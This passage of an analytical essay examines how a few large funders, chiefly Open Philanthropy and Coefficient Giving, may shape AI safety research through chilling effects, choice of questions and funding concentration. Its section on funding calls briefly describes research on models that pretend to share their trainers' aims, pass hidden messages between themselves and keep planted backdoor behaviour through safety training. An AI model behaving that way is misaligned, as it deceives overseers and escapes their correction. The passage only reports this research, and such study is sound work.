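Moskovitz has acknowledged a chilling effect too. In 2024, after Good Ventures decided to leave several areas, he discussed the decision online with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Moskovitz wrote that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", and that he had not been aiming for it and would try to mitigate it.

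The admission is weaker than it sounds, because Moskovitz was accepting Habryka's account of other people's feelings. He did not work in the office, so he trusted that account more than his own impression. Those people also seem to have been Open Philanthropy's staff, whose differing opinions he had just mentioned, rather than its grantees.

A grantee could learn more about what might endanger a renewal from another of his remarks. Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and discover that he had paid for the platform. A conference organiser could reasonably become more careful about whom to invite, but a researcher estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe would learn nothing from the remark about which answer Moskovitz preferred. He also complained that people blamed him even for things his foundation didn't do, which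 suggests that some of them overestimated how much he interfered.

Later that year, in Muehlhauser's lukeprog thread, Habryka claimed more directly that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could strongly influence whether Open Philanthropy got a grant approved. He thought criticising Open Philanthropy itself would also reduce the chance, but much less. He called this his "honest best guess" and gave no example. Muehlhauser replied to several of his other points but not to this one. Open Philanthropy had stopped funding part of Lightcone's work, so Habryka had experience of the funder and a grievance against it.

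He also suggested that the grantmakers' own judgement might suffer. Open Philanthropy had to stay aligned with its main donor, Good Ventures, so he expected its estimates of a grant's value to be less accurate where the donor had strong opinions connected with reputation. If he is right, the donor's record of accepting almost every grant that staff recommend is hard to interpret. Suppose staff want to recommend 100 grants but leave out ten because they expect the donor to refuse them. If the donor approves the other 90, its acceptance rate is 100%, even though its preferences ruled out a tenth of the grants staff wanted to recommend.

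An adviser to wealthy donors wrote in 2026 about sitting in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. The adviser also runs a fund that would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, and acknowledged this conflict of interest. The adviser didn't say whether any of the organisations worked on AI. Any organisation that depends on grants has to ask what its funders want, so the question alone is weak evidence of pressure. It would be more useful to know how often organisations changed a plan they otherwise thought best because of the answer.

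One critic of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, once dismissed fears about speaking out as social anxiety. The critic then applied to a leading longtermist organisation, which immediately rejected the application because the critic was not convinced of longtermism. The critic thought this was fair and appreciated the organisation's honesty, but concluded that the fears were more accurate than they had seemed.

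The organisation was selecting people, and it may reasonably want staff who believe in its purpose. But anyone who hears the story learns that published disagreement can lose someone a job, and may become more careful about what they publish. Selection by one organisation can therefore cause anticipation among people who have never applied to it.

### When the funder hides its opinion

A funder can try to stop researchers from adjusting to its beliefs by not sharing them. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the former CHAI researcher recalled asking someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about some question. The person declined to answer because they did not want grantees "overfitting" to the funder's beliefs. In machine learning, overfitting means fitting a model too closely to the data it has seen. The researcher found the refusal frustrating,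 and argued that people at CHAI had strong opinions and would not adopt the funder's without questioning them.

The policy can work if grantees have no idea what the funder thinks. Suppose a grantee will publish either a low or a high risk estimate. The grantee believes the chance of renewal is 0.8 if the estimate matches the funder's opinion and 0.7 if it does not, and the grant is again worth 100 units more than the next best option.

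| What the grantee believes | Chance of renewal with a low figure | Chance of renewal with a high figure | Cost of publishing the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder certainly prefers low figures | 0.80 | 0.70 | 10 units |
| The funder is 80% likely to prefer low figures | 0.78 | 0.72 | 6 units |
| Either preference is equally likely | 0.75 | 0.75 | none |

A grantee with no idea of the funder's opinion gains nothing by adjusting its figure to please the funder, but a guess with an 80% chance of being right restores more than half of the incentive. By 2021 grantees could make such a guess from Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports. Yudkowsky remembers staff doing nearly the opposite of refusing to answer when they talked to him about MIRI's chances of a grant. The organisation had many staff, who may have followed different policies, so both memories could be accurate.

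A funder that keeps its reasoning private gives grantees less to imitate, but it also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to correct. Published reasoning lets critics look for mistakes, as Yudkowsky did with Cotra's report.

The former CHAI researcher accepted that grantees may have conformed to Open Philanthropy's beliefs anyway. Some communities certainly deferred to those beliefs a good deal, but the researcher guessed that this came more from the staff's reputation as good thinkers than from their control of funding, and said that many people in Yudkowsky's circle defer to him for similar reasons. If so, some of the agreement between a funder and its grantees might exist even if the funder had no money to give. That agreement would not be the result of pressure, though it would still make the field's opinions less independent.

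### Silence about a funder and changes to findings

Most of the testimony is about silence on funders or the movement around them. The scholars Cremer described wanted to stop a critique, and Habryka warned about criticising a donor. Neither Cremer nor Habryka described a researcher who believed the risk was 30% but published 20%, or who misreported an experimental result. A researcher can hide a low opinion of a grantmaker and still report every finding accurately.

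The two problems are partly connected, because criticism of methods is part of research. Cremer and Kemp criticised how their field studied risk. If fear of losing funding had kept their paper from appearing, readers would have had one less reason to doubt other authors' estimates, even if those estimates were all sincere.

Several people in the lukeprog thread discussed whether people misstate their beliefs about AI. One commenter described "massive social pressure" among effective altruists to take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. According to this commenter, people who secretly suspect that the idea is nonsense may say diplomatically that the danger is hard to predict but worryingly high. Yudkowsky suspects that people who make this sort of statement are instead understating their worry, because a starker warning would be awkward in polite company. Another commenter pointed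 out that both could be happening, with sceptics toning down their views inside the movement and believers doing so outside it.

Matthew Barnett, who says he leans towards scepticism about the risk, said he did not feel his views had been censored much, though people had largely ignored his arguments. Another commenter thought Barnett's estimate of the risk was fairly close to the median, so he might not have much to hide. Barnett replied that he disagreed with the community in other ways, and that he is, for example, largely comfortable with humans losing power to AI. They were discussing social pressure and did not mention grants. A funder might add to that pressure, but some of it would probably exist without one.

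Open Philanthropy's defenders point to grantees who publicly criticise AI companies. Muehlhauser posted a list of examples in January 2025. It contained 32 links, 29 to posts on X, six of which were by the same person. Another link led to a safety index for which several grantees had graded AI companies, and another to an open letter that several had signed. Muehlhauser called the list a convenience sample, so it can't show how common such criticism is.

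The list is also weak evidence about whether grantees are willing to displease their funder. In the lukeprog thread, Muehlhauser had written that the companies' safety precautions were inadequate and that grantees and their senior employees criticised the companies too rarely. A grantee who attacked an AI company was therefore doing what a senior grantmaker had openly encouraged. Some grantees might even have exaggerated their criticism to please him. Grantees did have some reason for caution, since Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy had past or present connections to AI companies. Still, the list is better evidence that the companies hadn't silenced grantees than that the funder hadn't.

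Criticism of the funder is a better test. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million within weeks of its co-founder's public attack on Open Philanthropy. This counts against the idea that any criticism leads to punishment, although a famous critic with other donors may have less to fear than an early-career researcher.

### How often funders press for changes in other fields

Nobody in these disputes offered figures for how many AI safety researchers have changed something to please a funder, but researchers in other fields have answered questions about open pressure in three surveys. *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest, which covers every discipline. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues asked researchers who had published public health trials about their funders'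 behaviour. The third is a 2005 American survey by Brian Martinson, Melissa Anderson and Raymond de Vries, which is discussed in a letter in ASM News' *Scientists Behaving Badly*.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCrabb and colleagues | 98 authors of trials on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking or drug use | At least one of seven kinds of interference by the funder in a single trial | 18% |
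| Kaiser and colleagues | About 7,200 researchers in Norway | Changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from funders or other stakeholders within three years | About 5% |
| Martinson, Anderson and de Vries | More than 3,200 American scientists | Changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funding source within three years | 15.5% |

The shares are hard to compare because the first measures what funders did and the other two measure what researchers did in response. In the public health survey, the most common complaint, reported by 9%, was that a funder had been reluctant to see unfavourable results published. About 6% said a funder had asked them to alter their conclusions, and 2% said a funder had demanded changes to methods or analysis.

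Only half of the authors whom McCrabb and colleagues contacted took part. The true share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the others had experienced interference, to 59%, if all of them had. The survey would also have missed any trial whose funder had stopped publication completely, because the researchers found authors through published papers.

No author with only philanthropic funding reported any interference, but this is weak reassurance for AI safety because the survey included few such authors. Even if there had been ten and the true rate was 26%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them had any interference to report. The philanthropists may also have cared less about the results than a cause funder does.

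The letter in ASM News objects that the American question lumped together different acts. A funder may have good reasons to ask for a larger sample, and a scientist who agrees has changed the design under some pressure without misleading anyone, unlike a scientist who changes the results. Only 0.3% of the same scientists admitted to falsifying data, according to *Science & Technology*, so most of the 15.5% had probably changed something other than their results, unless they did change them but wouldn't call it "falsifying".

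It also matters whether a question asks people about their own experience or about researchers in general. In *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, 84.8% of 244 people at an Ethiopian university thought that pressure from funders has at least some influence on misconduct. People may believe this about researchers in general without ever having felt such pressure themselves. Much of the testimony about AI safety similarly comes from people who say that others are afraid.

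These surveys ask about open pressure, so none of them directly measures anticipation. To measure it, a survey of AI safety grantees would have to ask whether they had delayed, softened or abandoned something because of how a funder might react. It could also ask how much they thought disagreeing with the funder would reduce their chance of renewal. The funder could then compare those answers with what happened to grantees who publicly disagreed with it, allowing for differences in the quality of their work.

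Grantees might not answer honestly, but a randomised response technique can protect them. Kaiser and colleagues mention a Dutch survey that used one to ask about fabricating and falsifying data. In one version, each person secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a one must answer yes, those who roll a six must answer no, and everyone else tells the truth. A yes reveals little about the person who gave it, but the total is informative. If 30% of grantees said yes, about 17% of all grantees would have done so because of the die, and the true share who had changed something would be about 20%.

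This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 grantees, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the true share could be from 7% to 33%. The technique also can't detect adjustments researchers made without noticing.

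## Paying for some questions and not others

A funder that pays for research on some questions and not others could affect what the field appears to conclude, even if no grantee ever softened a finding to protect a grant.

### Five honest answers out of ten

Suppose a field has ten equally important open questions about AI. Honest research would give alarming answers to five and reassuring answers to the other five. A worried funder pays for research on four of the questions with alarming answers and one with a reassuring answer, and nobody studies the rest. The researchers work carefully and publish everything they find. As a result, 80% of the published findings are alarming, although the share would be 50% if all ten questions were studied.

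This could change the reader's opinion a lot. Suppose the reader starts with a 20% estimate that AI is dangerous, and each answer has a two-thirds chance of being alarming if AI is dangerous and a one-third chance if it isn't. An alarming answer then doubles the odds of danger, and a reassuring one halves them. All ten answers would cancel out and leave the estimate at 20%, but the five published answers multiply the odds by eight, which raises it to 67%.

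### What a careful reader would make of them

A defender of the funder can reply with a result from probability theory. What a person should expect to believe after a study, averaged over its possible results, equals what they believe before it. If H is the claim that AI is dangerous:

E[P(H | result)] = P(H)

For the reader at 20%, a single study has a 40% chance of an alarming result, which would raise the estimate to 33%, and a 60% chance of a reassuring one, which would lower it to 11%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 20%, which is where the reader started. The average would also match the starting estimate for any other question the funder picks. A funder who can't tell how studies will turn out can therefore affect how much a careful reader learns, but can't push that reader in a predictable direction.

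The funder in the example did know how the studies would turn out, but a reader who knew this could allow for it. Suppose the reader knows that the funder can foresee all ten answers, and will pay for four alarming ones and one reassuring one whenever the ten include that many. The reader then learns from the five findings only that at least four of the ten answers were alarming and at least one was reassuring. Assuming the answers are independent, the chance of that is 96% if AI is dangerous and 44% if it isn't. The reader's estimate should rise to about 35%, not 67%.

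Funders rarely know what a study will find, but the design of some studies makes the result predictable. A team that searches for any input that makes an AI system misbehave will nearly always find one. Suppose such a search succeeds 95% of the time when AI is dangerous and 85% of the time when it isn't. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that AI is dangerous should then raise that estimate to only 22% after a success. A failure would be much more informative, lowering the estimate to 8%, but failures are rare. A reader who just counts findings will give the success as much weight as any other alarming result.

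Readers can also misinterpret a lack of studies. A legislator might ask whether any research shows that a particular danger is exaggerated. If nobody has paid for such research, an honest adviser will say no, and the legislator may conclude that researchers looked and found nothing. An AI company could create the opposite impression by paying only for research on the benefits of its products.

Many safety studies provide no evidence about how large the danger is. A worried funder will want remedies, and a better way to monitor an AI system is useful whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%. But a large literature on remedies may persuade readers that the danger is well established, because they assume nobody would spend so much on a doubtful problem.

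### The questions funders have asked for

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical research in 21 areas. Staff starred the eight they were most eager to fund. Most of the eight concern ways AI systems might misbehave or escape control, such as inputs that make a model break its developer's rules, models that pretend to share their trainers' aims, and messages between models that carry a hidden meaning.

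Staff also said they would set a high bar for three areas, including conceptual research to help people think more clearly about the risks from powerful AI. An applicant who wanted to examine the arguments for worrying about AI faced a higher bar than one who wanted to look for worrying behaviour. The reason may have been practical, since a grantmaker can judge a planned experiment more easily than a planned argument. Staff acknowledged that their list was biased towards areas their evaluators knew, and said they might ask applicants to connect proposals to the scenarios that concerned Open Philanthropy.

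The detailed guide to the call, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), narrowed some of the questions further. Proposals on rule-breaking had to look for models that competently pursue a forbidden goal. Ordinary errors, such as invented facts, did not qualify, because staff expected these to disappear as developers made models more capable. If staff are wrong, the call will have produced little research on the errors that remain.

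However, the guide also invited studies that could be reassuring. It suggested testing whether models that appear to deceive their supervisors are "just role-playing", whether such failures are likely to cause trouble in practice, and whether a well-known alarming result would replicate. In that experiment, researchers planted hidden bad behaviour in a model, then trained the model on inputs designed to provoke misbehaviour. The training failed to remove the behaviour and sometimes made it worse. Another area in the call covered whether language models have stable goals at all. The list leans towards failures and remedies, but nobody could have predicted the answers to all its questions.

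In an earlier pair of calls, in 2023, Open Philanthropy planned to pay for better measurements of what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, can do in the real world. Ajeya Cotra, who led the work, expected it to bring superhuman AI closer, because developers could use the measurements too. She thought the benefits outweighed this harm, and the first one she named was convincing people that superhuman AI is coming soon, "if that's true". Agents might have done badly on the tests, but a funder who hopes research will persuade people of something has at least a guess about what it will find.

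Before launching the calls, Cotra asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing AI risk whether the calls would do more good than harm. She didn't want to launch something that most informed people would want to stop. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would still have been a slim majority of the 47.

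The survey was a reasonable check on whether the calls would be harmful, but a poor one on whether they asked the right questions. It told respondents to ignore what else the same effort could have achieved. One strong supporter still put the chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time at about 50%. Everyone she asked already worked on AI risk. The survey wasn't anonymous, and a critic argued that an independent party should have run it because Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field.

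In policy research, Open Philanthropy's staff chose questions by their likely effect on the world. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that they looked for work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI, especially by lowering the risk of catastrophe. The grantees didn't have to share that motive. Staff were wary of goals that could backfire, and the essay illustrates why with two imaginary grants of $1 million:

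| Grant | No effect | 100 units of benefit | 100 units of harm | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot backfire | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units |
| Can backfire | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units |

Staff were unsure about goals such as tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, because it might favour AI development in countries with lower safety standards. They were also unsure whether faster AI development would help or harm. This wariness probably affected advocacy more than research, since they paid for studies of which goals would help. But every question had to bear on transformative AI. In a later *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, Open Philanthropy wrote that AI could cause catastrophic harm within about 15 years. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists the six subjects the call covered, including law, international governance and the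 policies of leading AI companies. Someone studying discrimination by hiring software would have had to show how the work reduced the risk of catastrophe.

The sums have since grown much larger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and developing the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million, nearly as much as Coefficient committed to all this work in 2024, will support Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, so each grantmaker's sense of which questions matter has more influence than before.

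Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind at the same time, to find people who will start new AI safety organisations. *Project Tailwind* compares the institutions Coefficient wants with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors, and starts from the premise that "The world is not ready". That is a natural premise for building safety institutions, but it will not attract many founders who want to find out whether it is true. Some of Coefficient's other grants could help test it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received a three-year, $68 million renewal and is adding research on AI's economic effects. Its data could show that AI is advancing more slowly than Coefficient expects.

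### Questions with less money behind them

The price of research also affects which questions get answered. Researchers across AI safety and ethics told Bo and colleagues that they would value doing more studies of people. They rated lack of time as the largest barrier and lack of funding second. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to abandon a roughly $300,000 neuroscience study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. At those prices, a funder who split its money equally between the two kinds of research would get at least 300 computational papers for every study of people.

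Some subjects have attracted little money so far. *Request for proposals for AI x animals*, funded by Coefficient and two other funders, invited work on what AI will mean for animals. The organisers thought they could use about $500,000 well, an eightieth of the amount in the 2025 technical safety call. The figure partly reflects how few strong projects they expected to find. But there may be few projects because there has been little money, and we can't tell from the amount alone which came first.

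Coefficient is offering a larger sum, $10 million to $30 million, for research on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). The call covers benefits as well as risks. The sum is 1% to 3% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year.

In February 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, in an update to its *Request for Proposals* on using AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It would still consider the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than planned. The change may reduce work on one of the few ways to check experts' judgement about AI, although grantees such as Epoch still study where AI is heading.

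Offering money for a topic doesn't guarantee that researchers will move to it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied US National Institutes of Health grants for particular subjects and found that it takes a substantial amount of money to move a biomedical scientist even a small distance from their usual work. If AI researchers are similar, a call for proposals will mostly attract people who already work on something close to the funder's questions. Students and people changing careers have less invested in a subject, so fellowships may change a field's direction more cheaply than project grants.

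### When Good Ventures withdrew

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work, which it said made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that its leaders had spread themselves too thin and wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that they felt more "bought in" to. Good Ventures made the decision, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and it was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work. Good Ventures accepted that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them on.

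The announcement didn't list the abandoned areas, but someone familiar with the changes named the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates, including farmed shrimp. Oliver Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had also cut all funding for Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong. The case most relevant to AI was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject as a new focus area, but Good Ventures declined to pay for it, so this was not strictly an exit.

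Moskovitz explained his reasons in the online discussion where he acknowledged a chilling effect. He thought all the affected areas were probably valuable, but that they used up energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer than money. He wrote that work on digital minds encouraged the idea that people worried about AI safety because they feared conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films. He took back part of this explanation when readers concluded that he cared only about public relations. He also said he wasn't arguing against the research and hoped another donor would fund it.

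None of these reasons depends on whether AI systems are conscious. Good Ventures wasn't trying to avoid a particular answer, so its decision differs from the choice in the invented example. The decision shows that a donor can remove a question from a research programme because being associated with it causes the donor problems. The effect on the field's conclusions is hard to predict, but unusual or embarrassing questions are likely to lose funding most often.

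Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. Alexander Berger agreed with that description but thought it a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge".

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and proposals in a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, though for the time being it would judge both case by case. Berger didn't regard this as a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and could direct good projects to them.

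By then, other funders had already taken up digital minds. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* announced in May 2025 that Longview, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures would pay for fellowships and applied projects. *Digital minds in 2025* (2025) describes this as the first large-scale funding call devoted to AI consciousness and moral status. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* reports that the Navigation Fund later transferred its part to the Astera Institute, so the new arrangement was also somewhat unstable.

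In another round, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered project grants, typically of $50,000 to $2 million, and research fellowships of up to $150,000 a year. Longview's staff thought there should be at least ten times as much research on which features go with sentience and whether AI systems have them. They preferred open-minded work to advocacy, and warned against both ignoring conscious AI systems and treating unconscious ones as conscious.

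The new funders also favored some questions over others. Longview was less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind, and its ideal applicants would understand how digital minds relate to catastrophic risk from AI. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, zdgroff (2026) singled out the question of whether an AI system could experience something as good or bad, which researchers had given much less attention than whether it could be conscious at all.

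The episode is the closest thing AI safety has to a natural experiment on how funders' choices affect which questions get studied. It suggests that research on a question can continue after the largest donor refuses to fund it, since other donors provided money within about a year. But interest in digital minds was also growing for other reasons. The announcement of the 2025 round noted that 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models concerned the models' possible moral status. The new funders might have entered the subject anyway, or they might have done so because Good Ventures had left a gap and Open Philanthropy had publicly invited other donors to fill it.

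The digital minds case also can't show what happens to researchers who lose a grant, because it was a new area that Good Ventures declined to enter. The 2025 change on right-of-centre AI policy shows that the donor's position moved, but not how many projects had failed to start in the meantime. A better test would track what every grantee affected in 2024 went on to publish, alongside similar grantees in areas that Good Ventures kept. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the donor chose which areas to leave.

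### Paying for disagreement

Open Philanthropy has also paid people to argue against its views. In March 2023 it launched the AI Worldviews Contest, which invited essays that might change its staff's estimates of when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It received 135 entries and awarded six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000.

The judges liked some entries because they argued clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. One winning essay argued that interest rates showed financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. An Open Philanthropy staff member said the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, which was unsurprising because the contest sought the best challenges to the funder's outlook. The judges' own estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Their estimates of the chance that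 such AI would cause an existential catastrophe, if it arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 prize for a tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy's staff considered the best recent challenge to their views on AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended two grants, totaling $6.3 million over three years, for the institute's future research. Those grants are stronger evidence of openness than the essay prizes because they paid for research whose results Open Philanthropy couldn't know in advance, whereas an essay prize mostly rewards arguments that people can already make.

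The contest awards upset one reader because they made it look as if Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried just as the problem became urgent, which the organisers hadn't intended. A staff member had already said in the same discussion that the winning entries hadn't changed the judges' views much, but the reader wanted the announcement itself to make that clear. Counting the winning essays to gauge informed opinion about AI risk would have given too calm a picture, because the funder had asked for challenges to its own concern.

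Researchers whose questions don't interest Coefficient can try funders with different priorities. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Tallinn's interests include certifying data centres, AI for healthcare, and AI that assists human intelligence. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call directed applicants to other funding sources, including Schmidt Sciences and several programmes at the British government's AI Security Institute. These funders disagree about remedies and methods, so a proposal that one rejects may suit another. But they all have programmes for making AI safer, so a researcher seeking several years of support to argue that the catastrophic risks are small would have a weaker case at any of them.

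## Depending on one source for a career

A researcher whom no funder will support has to find other work, and the field loses what that person would have gone on to say. We can call this selection by exit. It is more likely when researchers depend on one funder. That dependence also puts pressure on those who stay, because losing a grant does more harm to their careers when they have no other funder to turn to.

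In an invented example, 30 of a field's 100 researchers disagree with its main funder about something important. Each year the funder renews grants for 90% of the researchers who agree with it and 75% of those who don't, perhaps because its staff honestly find the dissenters' work less convincing. If nobody new joins, the makeup of the field after five years depends on how many of the dropped researchers find another funder.

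| Dropped researchers who find another funder | Researchers left after five years | Share who disagree with the main funder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 15% |
| Half | 70 | 22% |
| All | 100 | 30% |

A survey of the 48 who remain in the first case would find sincere people who mostly agree with their funder. An investigator would have to trace the other 52 and ask why they left. A low departure rate wouldn't prove that the field was healthy either, since dissenters who hide their disagreement may keep their grants.

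### How concentrated the money is

A public digest of AI safety funders from 2026 gives amounts for the main ones, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
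| Five smaller funders | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Coefficient's share was 72% in 2025 and should fall to 56% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. On these figures, that number rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

Many of the amounts are guesses. Longview's figure for 2026 is double what it appears to have moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is also an estimate, and without it Coefficient's share would be 65%. Some money appears twice because Coefficient also funds organisations that make their own grants. Two of the smaller funders have no figure for 2026. The digest also leaves out spending by AI companies and governments, so it measures concentration in philanthropic funding, not in all funding for AI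 safety work.

Coefficient Giving's share would fall only to 70% if its own 2025 total of $351 million replaced the digest's $400 million. Coefficient reported committing $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of that money will last grantees several years, so the figure overstates what they can spend in 2026.

A funder's share of the field doesn't show how much any one organisation depends on that funder. The research nonprofit FAR.AI had several funders for 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund backed by an industry body, and says this variety helps FAR.AI maintain research independence. It doesn't give each supporter's share, so FAR.AI could still depend on one of them.

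### Whether anyone could take over

The adviser to wealthy donors who described organisations asking what Coefficient would think has proposed a more useful test, which is whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if its main funder left. The adviser believes that many of Coefficient's grantees, in AI safety and other causes, could not find another majority funder.

How much a grantee depends on one funder varies greatly with how much money it needs. A researcher who needs $100,000 has many more places to ask than an organization the size of Redwood Research. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood. That is at least $35 million a year, as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees in 2025. To become Redwood's majority funder, another donor would have to give more than half of that every year. Longview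 might manage it if it grows as expected, but few others could.

Coefficient also encourages its strongest grantees to spend more, for example on computing and salaries. Epoch AI's three-year, $68 million renewal comes to about $23 million a year, compared with less than $9 million a year over the previous four years. The larger grant lets Epoch do more and gives it three years of security. But if Coefficient left after that, a replacement funder would have to provide more than twice as much per year as Coefficient did before the renewal to keep the same staff and projects going.

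The adviser would rather have two Coefficient Givings of the present size than one twice as big. A grantee's survival can now depend on one programme officer's uncertain judgement, and nobody else can make up for that officer's blind spots. A scandal or financial loss at the main funder would hurt the whole field. One organisation is also unlikely to judge a $100,000 start-up grant and a $100 million expansion equally well, and everyone else tends to adopt its opinion of what deserves evaluation.

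The adviser concedes that new foundations might poach experienced staff from existing ones, would probably make worse grants at first, and may add little variety if they hire people who think alike. Two foundations can also fund the same project by accident, and they lose some economies of scale. The adviser worries most about the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful project goes ahead because just one of several people who can each act alone is too optimistic about it.

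This objection is hard to separate from the main argument for having more funders, because a second funder can back a good project that the first rejected, or a bad one. Suppose any one funder has a 20% chance of backing a good but unpopular project and a 5% chance of backing a harmful one.

| | One funder | Five who judge independently | Five who reach one shared verdict half the time | Five who always agree |
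|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but unpopular project gets money | 20% | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| Harmful project gets money | 5% | 23% | 14% | 5% |

The adviser replies that there is only enough money for perhaps fifteen large funders, and that funders can warn one another about dangerous projects. A single funder would also have no peers to talk it out of a mistake. These are reasonable answers, but funders who share warnings about projects may also start sharing opinions about which researchers are good. That would move them towards the right of the table, where having more funders helps dissenters less.

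Coefficient's leaders accept part of the argument. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of AI safety funding, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It had sometimes wished other funders had made different bets. Many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their funding from any single source, so a dollar from another funder could let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

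That rule protects grantees from depending too heavily on Good Ventures but creates a milder dependence on their other donors. If a grantee refuses to take more than half its budget from Good Ventures, then losing $1 million from its other donors means it must also turn down $1 million from Good Ventures. The other donors' opinions then matter out of proportion to their share of the budget, which helps only if those opinions differ from Good Ventures'.

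### The collapse of the Future Fund

Grantees have already lost a large funder. The Future Fund gave away money for the FTX Foundation, cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nonprofits lost promised grants they had counted on, and the bankruptcy led to demands for the return of money already paid out. The adviser points out that the fund's collapse did great damage even though it had provided a relatively small part of the movement's funding at the time. If Coefficient had vanished in 2025, the other funders in the digest would have had $154 million between them to support everyone.

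The collapse taught effective altruists not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that studies wild animal welfare (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But avoiding that reliance is hard when one funder provides most of the money.

The bankruptcy could also help separate selection from pressure, because the loss of funding was accidental. A researcher could list everyone who lost a Future Fund grant, find out who left the field, and check whether they had held different views from those who stayed. If people who lost grants and then applied to Open Philanthropy moved towards its published estimates, while similar researchers with secure funding did not, that would suggest pressure. The comparison with securely funded researchers would be especially important because ChatGPT came out within weeks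 of the collapse and could have changed views in both groups.

### Other ways to earn a living

Some researchers could earn far more at an AI company than on a grant. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote in his 2026 letter that people the funder tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at big AI companies. Many researchers do take such jobs. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient has supported since 2019, reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and Berger says they make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

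A machine learning engineer with such an offer has little financial reason to fear a grantmaker. But companies want some skills much more than others, and a philosopher who doubts the main arguments about AI risk, or a campaigner who wants to stop AI development, is less likely to get an offer. Others would refuse one because they think the companies are doing harm. The researchers best protected from a funder's displeasure may therefore be those whose skills and opinions suit the companies.

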